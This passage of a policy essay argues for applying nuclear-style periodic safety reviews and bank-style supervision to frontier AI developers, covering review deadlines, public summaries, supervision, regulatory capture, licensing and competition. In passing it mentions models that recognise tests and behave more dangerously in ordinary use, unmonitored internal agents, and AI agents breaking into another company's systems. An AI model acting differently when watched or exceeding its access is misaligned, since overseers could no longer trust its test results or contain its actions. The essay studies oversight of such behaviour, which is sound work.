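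Companies can easily neglect deadlines once they have approval. In the final episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Craig Deckard says that drug companies don't always do the monitoring required after a medicine goes on sale. The system focuses mostly on testing before approval, and regulators lack the resources to follow up on everything afterwards.

It is best to tie the deadline for fixing a problem to the developer's next important step. Suppose a reviewer finds in March that a developer doesn't monitor its AI agents during training, and the developer agrees to start by 30 June. If it misses that date, it can keep running its existing models but can't begin using a more capable one internally. Similar restrictions seem to have worked on Wells Fargo, which corrected its resolution plan within months.

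Homewood and colleagues point out that a company may make an inadequate repair just to end the delay sooner. The reviewer should therefore check the repair before the restriction ends. Restricting only a few important steps also helps, because a company that has to fix every minor fault before it can do anything will have little patience for reviews.

### A public summary

The IAEA recommends that operators publish a summary of each PSR, and the Fed publishes every bank's stress test result. A useful summary of an AI review would list the main findings, any disagreement between the company and the reviewer, the evidence the reviewer could not see, and what the approval did not cover.

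There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help an attacker and employees may speak more freely in private. The nuclear industry's international association keeps its peer review results confidential for member plants.

Regulators may also fear the consequences of reporting bad news. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Kathryn Judge, like Barr, attributes much of the credibility of the 2009 bank stress tests to the $700 billion in public money behind them. An AI regulator without similar funding might hesitate to declare a model unsafe if hospitals and banks depended on it. To report its findings frankly, it would first need a plan for keeping those services running, for example by switching them to an older model.

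Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to the regulator, and publishing a redacted version. Khan notes that terms such as "trade secrets" are broad enough to justify removing almost anything. An official who has read the full text should therefore settle disputes about redactions. A simpler safeguard is to let the reviewer say publicly whether the company removed anything, as METR's agreement with Anthropic already does.

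### Warnings and buffers across the industry

Even a good review of each company could miss a danger that several companies share. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) argues that bank regulators learned this in 2008, and proposes two sector-wide measures for the models that developers use internally.

The first measure is an early warning system. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would alert expert groups that had already prepared responses. If the same method of bypassing safeguards worked at two companies, the coordinator could see the pattern even if neither company knew about the other's case.

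The other measure adapts bank capital buffers. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, such as tighter isolation, slower deployment and more audits. Requirements would rise when AI was advancing quickly across the industry and fall when progress slowed. Mehta uses three measurements to set them:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by its autonomy and by its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
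- Cumulative Red-Team Hours is the time experts have spent trying to break the model, weighted by their independence and access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

Weighting the hours can change the result considerably. With Mehta's illustrative figures, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions count as 200, because that level of access has a weight of 0.2. For equally independent testers with full access to the model's internal workings, 300 hours count as 300.

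Companies would have an incentive to improve the numbers without reducing the danger. Banks did this by choosing favourable assumptions when they calculated their own risk weights. International regulators responded by setting a floor for a bank's own calculation at 72.5% of the standard one. Mehta similarly wants developers to publish a standardised score beside their own.

Mehta also concedes that the measurements are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. Nobody has tested them in practice, so it would be premature to base legal requirements on them. The warning system doesn't depend on the measurements and could start sooner. The attack on Hugging Face shows why developers need a way to alert each other.

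### A pause commitment under review

Anthropic removed its general promise to pause on 24 February 2026. Suppose it had needed a regulator's permission and had begun a review in the style of a periodic safety review in September 2025.

| Date | PSR-style procedure | Anthropic's actual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Company and regulator agree the basis document | Company decides what to reconsider |
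| 30 September | Cut-off date for new evidence | No cut-off date required |
| October and November | Staff review the framework; outside specialists check their evidence | No outside review of the change required |
| December | A team that includes newcomers considers all the changes together | No combined assessment required |
| 15 January 2026 | Company submits a plan with binding dates | Company publishes goals that are "not hard commitments" |
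| 24 February | Regulator decides and publishes its reasons | New policy takes effect after the board's approval |

The basis document would include the old policy in the standard for the review and classify removing any promise to halt as a major change. Anthropic would then have to show that the promise no longer reduced the risk, or that something else would reduce it at least as well.

The reviewers would assess each of Anthropic's reasons separately. The company said that its tests of biological knowledge gave unclear results. Unclear results are a good reason to improve the tests or redefine the threshold, but they don't justify letting the company continue without adequate safeguards.

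Anthropic also said that no company acting alone could yet protect its models against the most capable state attackers. In a PSR, this would count as a shortfall with no practicable remedy, to be checked again later. The regulator would decide whether operation was safe enough in the meantime. Anthropic instead moved the most demanding standards into its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's remaining argument was that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. Whether that is true depends on how advanced the competitors are and what precautions they take. Anthropic cannot see much of this, but a regulator that reviewed every leading developer could check it.

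In December, the combined assessment would cover all 86 material changes that Zhu later counted. The team might accept removing the pause or moving the security audits to another document, but object to doing both.

Anthropic could offer replacements in its plan, such as better biological tests by June and complete records of critical development work by September. It could also include an emergency shutdown plan. Mehta thinks shutdown plans are more necessary now that Anthropic has dropped its pause commitment, and compares them to banks' living wills.

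The regulator could then accept the plan, refuse it and leave the old promise in place, or let Anthropic drop the pause only for safeguards that needed government help. Under the third option, the pause would still apply to safeguards the company could build alone, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. This option best fits the evidence on security. The regulator could also answer the argument about competitors by imposing the same condition on every developer in its jurisdiction, which Anthropic had no power to do.

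A regulator might also have approved the change exactly as Anthropic wrote it, especially under a government that cared more about competitiveness. But the regulator would have had to publish its reasons, and the old policy would have stayed in force during the 25-week review. During that time, Anthropic could not have released a model that reached the next threshold without the safeguards it had promised.

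## Where the analogy breaks down

Five differences weaken the case for using nuclear and banking reviews as a model for AI. AI changes faster, its dangers are harder to measure, and most developers don't need a licence. Regulators may struggle to recruit capable and independent reviewers, and a company that waits for approval may fall behind its competitors.

AI development moves too fast for scheduled reviews to be enough on their own. Without an agreed measure of risk, regulators also can't set a minimum standard like the capital ratio banks must meet. The other three differences make reviews harder to staff and enforce but don't rule them out.

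### How often to review

The IAEA bases its ten-year interval on how much is likely to change at or around a nuclear plant in that time. Similar changes happen much faster at an AI developer.

| Change at a nuclear plant | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Standards, knowledge and methods of analysis develop | Anthropic redefined one of its thresholds twice in 2026 |
| Modifications accumulate | Developers release several models a year |
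| Equipment ages | Attackers find new ways around existing safeguards |
| Operating experience grows | Companies learn from security incidents |
| The operator runs the plant differently | Developers let AI agents do more of their research |
| Homes or factories appear nearby | Customers connect models to more of their own systems |
| Staff leave and management structures change | Much the same |

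OpenAI made at least three major releases in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.6 in June and Astra in September. If it had reviewed its framework every January, all three would have come out between reviews. Its models also went from their first High rating for cybersecurity under the framework to a Critical one in about seven months, so both ratings could have fallen between two yearly reviews.

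Counting model releases exaggerates the problem, though. Developers already test their major models before release, and a new model doesn't necessarily make a threshold wrong. The IAEA warns against tying a plant's review to its refuelling cycle for a similar reason. The interval between reviews of an AI framework should depend on how long its thresholds and safeguards remain suitable.

Reviews also can't be too frequent, because a thorough one takes time. The imagined PSR-style review of Anthropic's pause commitment took 25 weeks. If Anthropic repeated it every six months, each review would start about a week after the previous one ended. Even an annual review would take up nearly half of the reviewers' time.

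A full review every year therefore seems reasonable, with shorter reviews of the relevant parts of the framework whenever a model might have reached a higher danger level, a serious incident occurs, or the company wants to weaken a commitment. Under this rule, OpenAI would have done extra reviews in February and August 2026.

No schedule of periodic reviews would have caught OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems in July 2026. A rule requiring a review after certain events could have prompted one, but Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about that summer's hacking failures only because the companies disclosed them. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar cases could go unreported unless regulators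 interpret the requirement in light of its purpose.

### Supervision between reviews

The main reply to the problem of speed is to let officials monitor developers continuously, with periodic reviews as a deeper check. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes a law barring companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the company's work, safety measures and test results, and could then ask for more information, interview staff or sit in on meetings.

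At first, supervisors might do little more than pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

In a 2026 essay, Bennett argues that supervision should also be continuous, with a team dedicated to each company. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the supervisors examine particular subjects in depth less often. AI supervisors could work the same way. Bennett thinks they could do most of this work remotely, but should examine a model's inner workings on the company's premises so that they don't need their own copy.

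Suppose a developer's weekly report shows that it now runs 1,000 AI agents, up from 500, but its monitoring software covers only 600 of them. The supervisor can ask for the logs that day and tell the company to stop the other 400 until it can monitor them. A review the following January might find the same gap, but by then the 400 agents could have run unmonitored for months. The January review would still be useful for a less urgent question, such as whether the monitoring software looks for the right kinds of behaviour.

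Supervisors could also learn about decisions made too early for pre-release tests to influence. Leicht argues in *Send Them In* that many of the worst risks come from how a company works, including how it sets up a training run. Leicht proposes permanently placing a few people from an outside organisation inside each company, with access to its internal messages and logs and the ability to question its executives.

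Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only when no other form of regulation could achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion. Wills believes AI meets these conditions. The argument is persuasive for internal company work that changes from week to week, but less so for duties that a simple rule can cover, such as publishing every change to a safety framework.

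### Doubts from bank supervision

The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse show that officials can have extensive access to a company and still not prevent its collapse. Tarullo gives several reasons to expect more such failures, and most of them would apply to AI.

Outsiders can see when bank supervisors are too strict, but rarely when they are too lenient. A bank that objects to a demand can complain to senior officials or a friendly member of Congress. If supervisors overlook a flaw in the bank's risk model, hardly anyone outside the bank can notice it, and it may do no harm until a crisis years later. Tarullo contrasts this with pollution, where other people can often see the effects of weak enforcement fairly quickly.

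Regulators also face political pressure to be lenient in good times, because most households and businesses want credit now and don't worry about a distant crisis. In 2006 American regulators proposed guidance on the risks of lending for commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many after heavy losses on such loans. AI supervisors could face similar pressure from businesses and users who want better models.

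Agency leaders can also weaken supervision without changing any public rule. They might require staff to gather more evidence before acting, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how much this had reduced protection.

Tarullo's evidence is limited because the public usually learns how supervisors work only after a bank fails, so their successes remain hidden. Studies of larger groups of banks suggest that, overall, supervision has made banks safer. Tarullo asks whether supervision is effective enough to deal with serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the formal rules.

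These doubts are a good reason to keep scheduled reviews alongside supervision. A fixed scope and date would stop supervisors from putting off a subject, as they did with interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank. A published summary would also give outsiders some evidence of whether supervisors were doing their job, which confidential supervision rarely provides.

### Finding reviewers and keeping them independent

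AI developers can pay their staff far more than a government agency can. Wills thinks an agency could still attract good people by offering them the chance to serve the public and influence important decisions. Experience in banking suggests that this attracts some good people, but not enough. Tarullo praises the best bank supervisors, but doubts that the average supervisor assigned to a large bank can detect dangers that the rules don't already control.

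Supervising banks has also become harder. The combined assets of America's five largest bank holding companies rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022. The banks' move beyond ordinary loans into securities and derivatives made their business more complicated.

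Staffing an AI agency would be easier in one respect, because there are few leading developers. Bennett reports that in 2014 the Fed assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would need only 75 to 100 people. The developers could pay for them through fees, as banks often do, so the agency could offer higher salaries without relying on general taxation. It would still have to find that many people who understood the technology and were willing to leave the industry or stay out of it.

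#### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Bennett distinguishes capture through money, as when a supervisor hopes for a well-paid job at the company, from capture through culture, as when a supervisor who spends every day with the company's staff starts to think like them. Both are more dangerous under supervision than under fixed rules because supervisors have so much discretion.

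Tarullo finds the simple versions of this argument unconvincing. A bank that wants to hire a former supervisor has good reason to choose a rigorous one, and some research suggests that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise. Tarullo is more concerned about incentives inside the agency. Supervisors who expect their superiors to overrule them may stop raising problems, because a bank may ignore them once it learns they have lost their superiors' support.

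Wills recommends moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. Japan's nuclear regulator moved its staff too often for them to build expertise. Five years is a better compromise, although a supervisor's knowledge of an AI company could become outdated well before then.

Wills also suggests examining one subject at several companies at once. For example, one team could check how five developers monitor their internal agents. The team would be less likely to adopt any one company's view, and it might notice a weakness that all five shared. Banking regulators have used such examinations for years, but Tarullo reports that the Federal Reserve sharply restricted them in 2026.

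Supervisors would also be attractive targets for hackers because they could see the secrets of every leading developer. Keeping the most sensitive evidence at the companies would reduce this risk. These problems of skill, independence and security make reviews more expensive, but none justifies letting developers review themselves, since their staff have an even stronger interest in a favourable result.

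### Measuring the danger

Bennett notes that there is no agreed way to measure how safe an AI model is. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, estimate a reactor's core damage frequency, which is how often they would expect an accident to severely damage its core. If a new backup pump would reduce the estimate from once in 100,000 years of operation to once in 200,000, the operator and regulator can see that the pump would halve the estimated risk, and compare that benefit with its cost. Bank regulators can similarly require banks to hold common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital worth at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

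Bank regulators can't measure risk directly either, so the contrast with AI is smaller than it looks. Tarullo points out that no instrument can show that a bank has a 1% chance of failing, whereas an environmental agency can measure the pollution that leaves a factory. Bank regulators look at capital and liquid assets instead, which can mislead, as Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio did. Nuclear risk estimates can also be incomplete, like those in Japan that left out tsunamis.

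Bank regulators can check their indirect measures of risk against the records of many failed banks, and nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves break. AI has not caused a catastrophe, so developers have no record of which test scores precede one. A developer might report that a model completed 30% of a set of simulated attacks, but nobody can reliably convert that figure into a probability of serious harm.

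Some AI models can also recognise a test and may behave differently because of it, which equipment such as a pump can't do. Suppose a model that recognises its tests gives dangerous help in response to one request in 100 during them, but one in ten in ordinary use. A reviewer who relied on the tests would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten. Banks also adjust to tests they can predict, but their managers make the adjustments, and reviewers can question the managers and read their records.

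Supervisors could partly solve this problem by comparing test results with anonymised logs of how the model behaves in ordinary use. If the logs showed failures ten times as often as the tests, supervisors would know not to trust the test result. However, logs can't show how a model would behave in a dangerous situation that hasn't yet occurred. Bennett also suggests giving supervisors access to the model's written reasoning and, if the methods become good enough, letting them study its inner workings.

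The lack of a measure of AI risk is a more serious objection to copying stress tests than to copying periodic safety reviews. A formula for AI like the one the Fed uses to set banks' capital buffers would give a precise answer based on very uncertain evidence. Periodic safety reviews rely much more on judgement. Even without a measure, reviewers of an AI framework can check whether the tests are suitable, whether the company followed its own rules, and whether another developer has a better safeguard.

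### Permission to operate

A nuclear plant or bank needs a licence, so its regulator can attach conditions to the right to operate. Most AI developers can train and release a model without one, so there is no licence for a regulator to withhold. The EU is a partial exception, because it can restrict or recall a model after release.

In June 2026, US President Trump issued an executive order that created a voluntary system for testing advanced models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights a clause stating that the order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

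The government has used something close to a licensing power, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed. The Center for American Progress argues that the testing system is voluntary "in name only". In late June OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* describes such interventions as a "shadow AI policy" that shapes the industry without clear rules.

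Before a periodic safety review begins, the operator knows which standards it has to meet. By contrast, the White House completed its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it.

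The history of American banking also shows why the power to withdraw permission isn't enough. An 1863 law let the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency close a national bank that broke certain rules, but gave it few milder options. Tarullo explains that the agency might tolerate a breach because closing the bank could reduce the supply of credit by more than the breach justified. In 1966 Congress let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it let them impose fines.

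An AI regulator that could only ban a model or do nothing would face the same problem. If a developer were three weeks late with a safety report, removing a model that millions of people used would be disproportionate. A daily fine, or a ban on starting the next training run until the report arrived, would be a more believable threat.

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

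| Bill | Main approach |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations do the testing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release; models must meet official safety standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations do the testing; no binding federal safety standards |

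The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the supervision that Wills and Bennett recommend. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, more than twice as long as OpenAI's models took to go from High to Critical.

Until Congress acts, the government depends mainly on promises from AI companies. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline and still have no completed review a year later.

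Regulators in most places can't yet give the kind of sign-off that a PSR requires, because current law doesn't provide for licensing AI developers. A legislature could change that, but American courts might then have to decide how far the constitutional protection of free speech limits a licensing law.

### Competition between companies and countries

When EDF shuts a reactor for six months, it loses income, but a foreign operator can't use that time to overtake it permanently. An AI developer that delays a model for six months could lose customers, investors and its technical lead. OpenAI's framework already allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

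Much of a review needn't delay the company, which can keep working under its existing framework while reviewers examine it. Del 	ays occur when the regulator blocks a release or refuses to relax a safeguard. Within one country, the regulator can reduce the resulting competitive disadvantage by applying the same rule to every leading developer.

A national regulator can't require safety reviews of foreign developers. RANE warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said it did not want them to become the long-term default. Concern about foreign competition is a stronger objection to long delays than to reviews in general. A 30-day wait before a company weakens a safeguard is unlikely to determine which country leads in AI, but an indefinite ban on a leading model might.

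Nuclear history suggests that rival countries struggle to agree on common controls. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an analysis concluding that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to that analysis, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from acquiring them.

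Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments with tense relations review one another's reports on power plant safety without giving up control of their own reactors. They could do the same with reviews of AI developers' safety frameworks if they left out the most sensitive technical details. But other governments can only question a weak framework, not stop a country from approving it, so competition between countries still seriously limits how strict any one regulator can be.

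### When nuclear comparisons mislead

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Researchers often warn that AI is software and therefore harder to monitor than uranium, that it develops faster, and that private companies dominate it. They also point out that governments disagree about AI's risks, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious.

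Hatz argues that even when two technologies differ, comparing them can supply concepts, encourage people to consider ambitious policies, and show what is unlikely to work. For example, researchers have proposed controlling advanced computer chips partly because they concluded that inspectors couldn't monitor AI software the way they monitor nuclear material.

Hatz selected works that drew explicit lessons from the nuclear field, so the sample probably favours researchers who find the comparison useful. Many of them also criticise it, especially when others propose an AI version of the IAEA. The works on domestic safety regulation, the group closest to periodic review, are more optimistic.

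Copying a procedure directly requires a much closer similarity than borrowing a concept, so Hatz's argument doesn't justify it. A comparison misleads when the procedure depends on a condition that AI doesn't meet. A ten-year review interval works only if what is being reviewed changes slowly, and a numerical risk limit works only if reviewers can estimate the risk. Agreeing the terms of a review before anyone sees the results requires much less, because it is useful whenever the reviewed organisation might later want to change the terms. AI developers have at least as much reason to want that as nuclear operators do.
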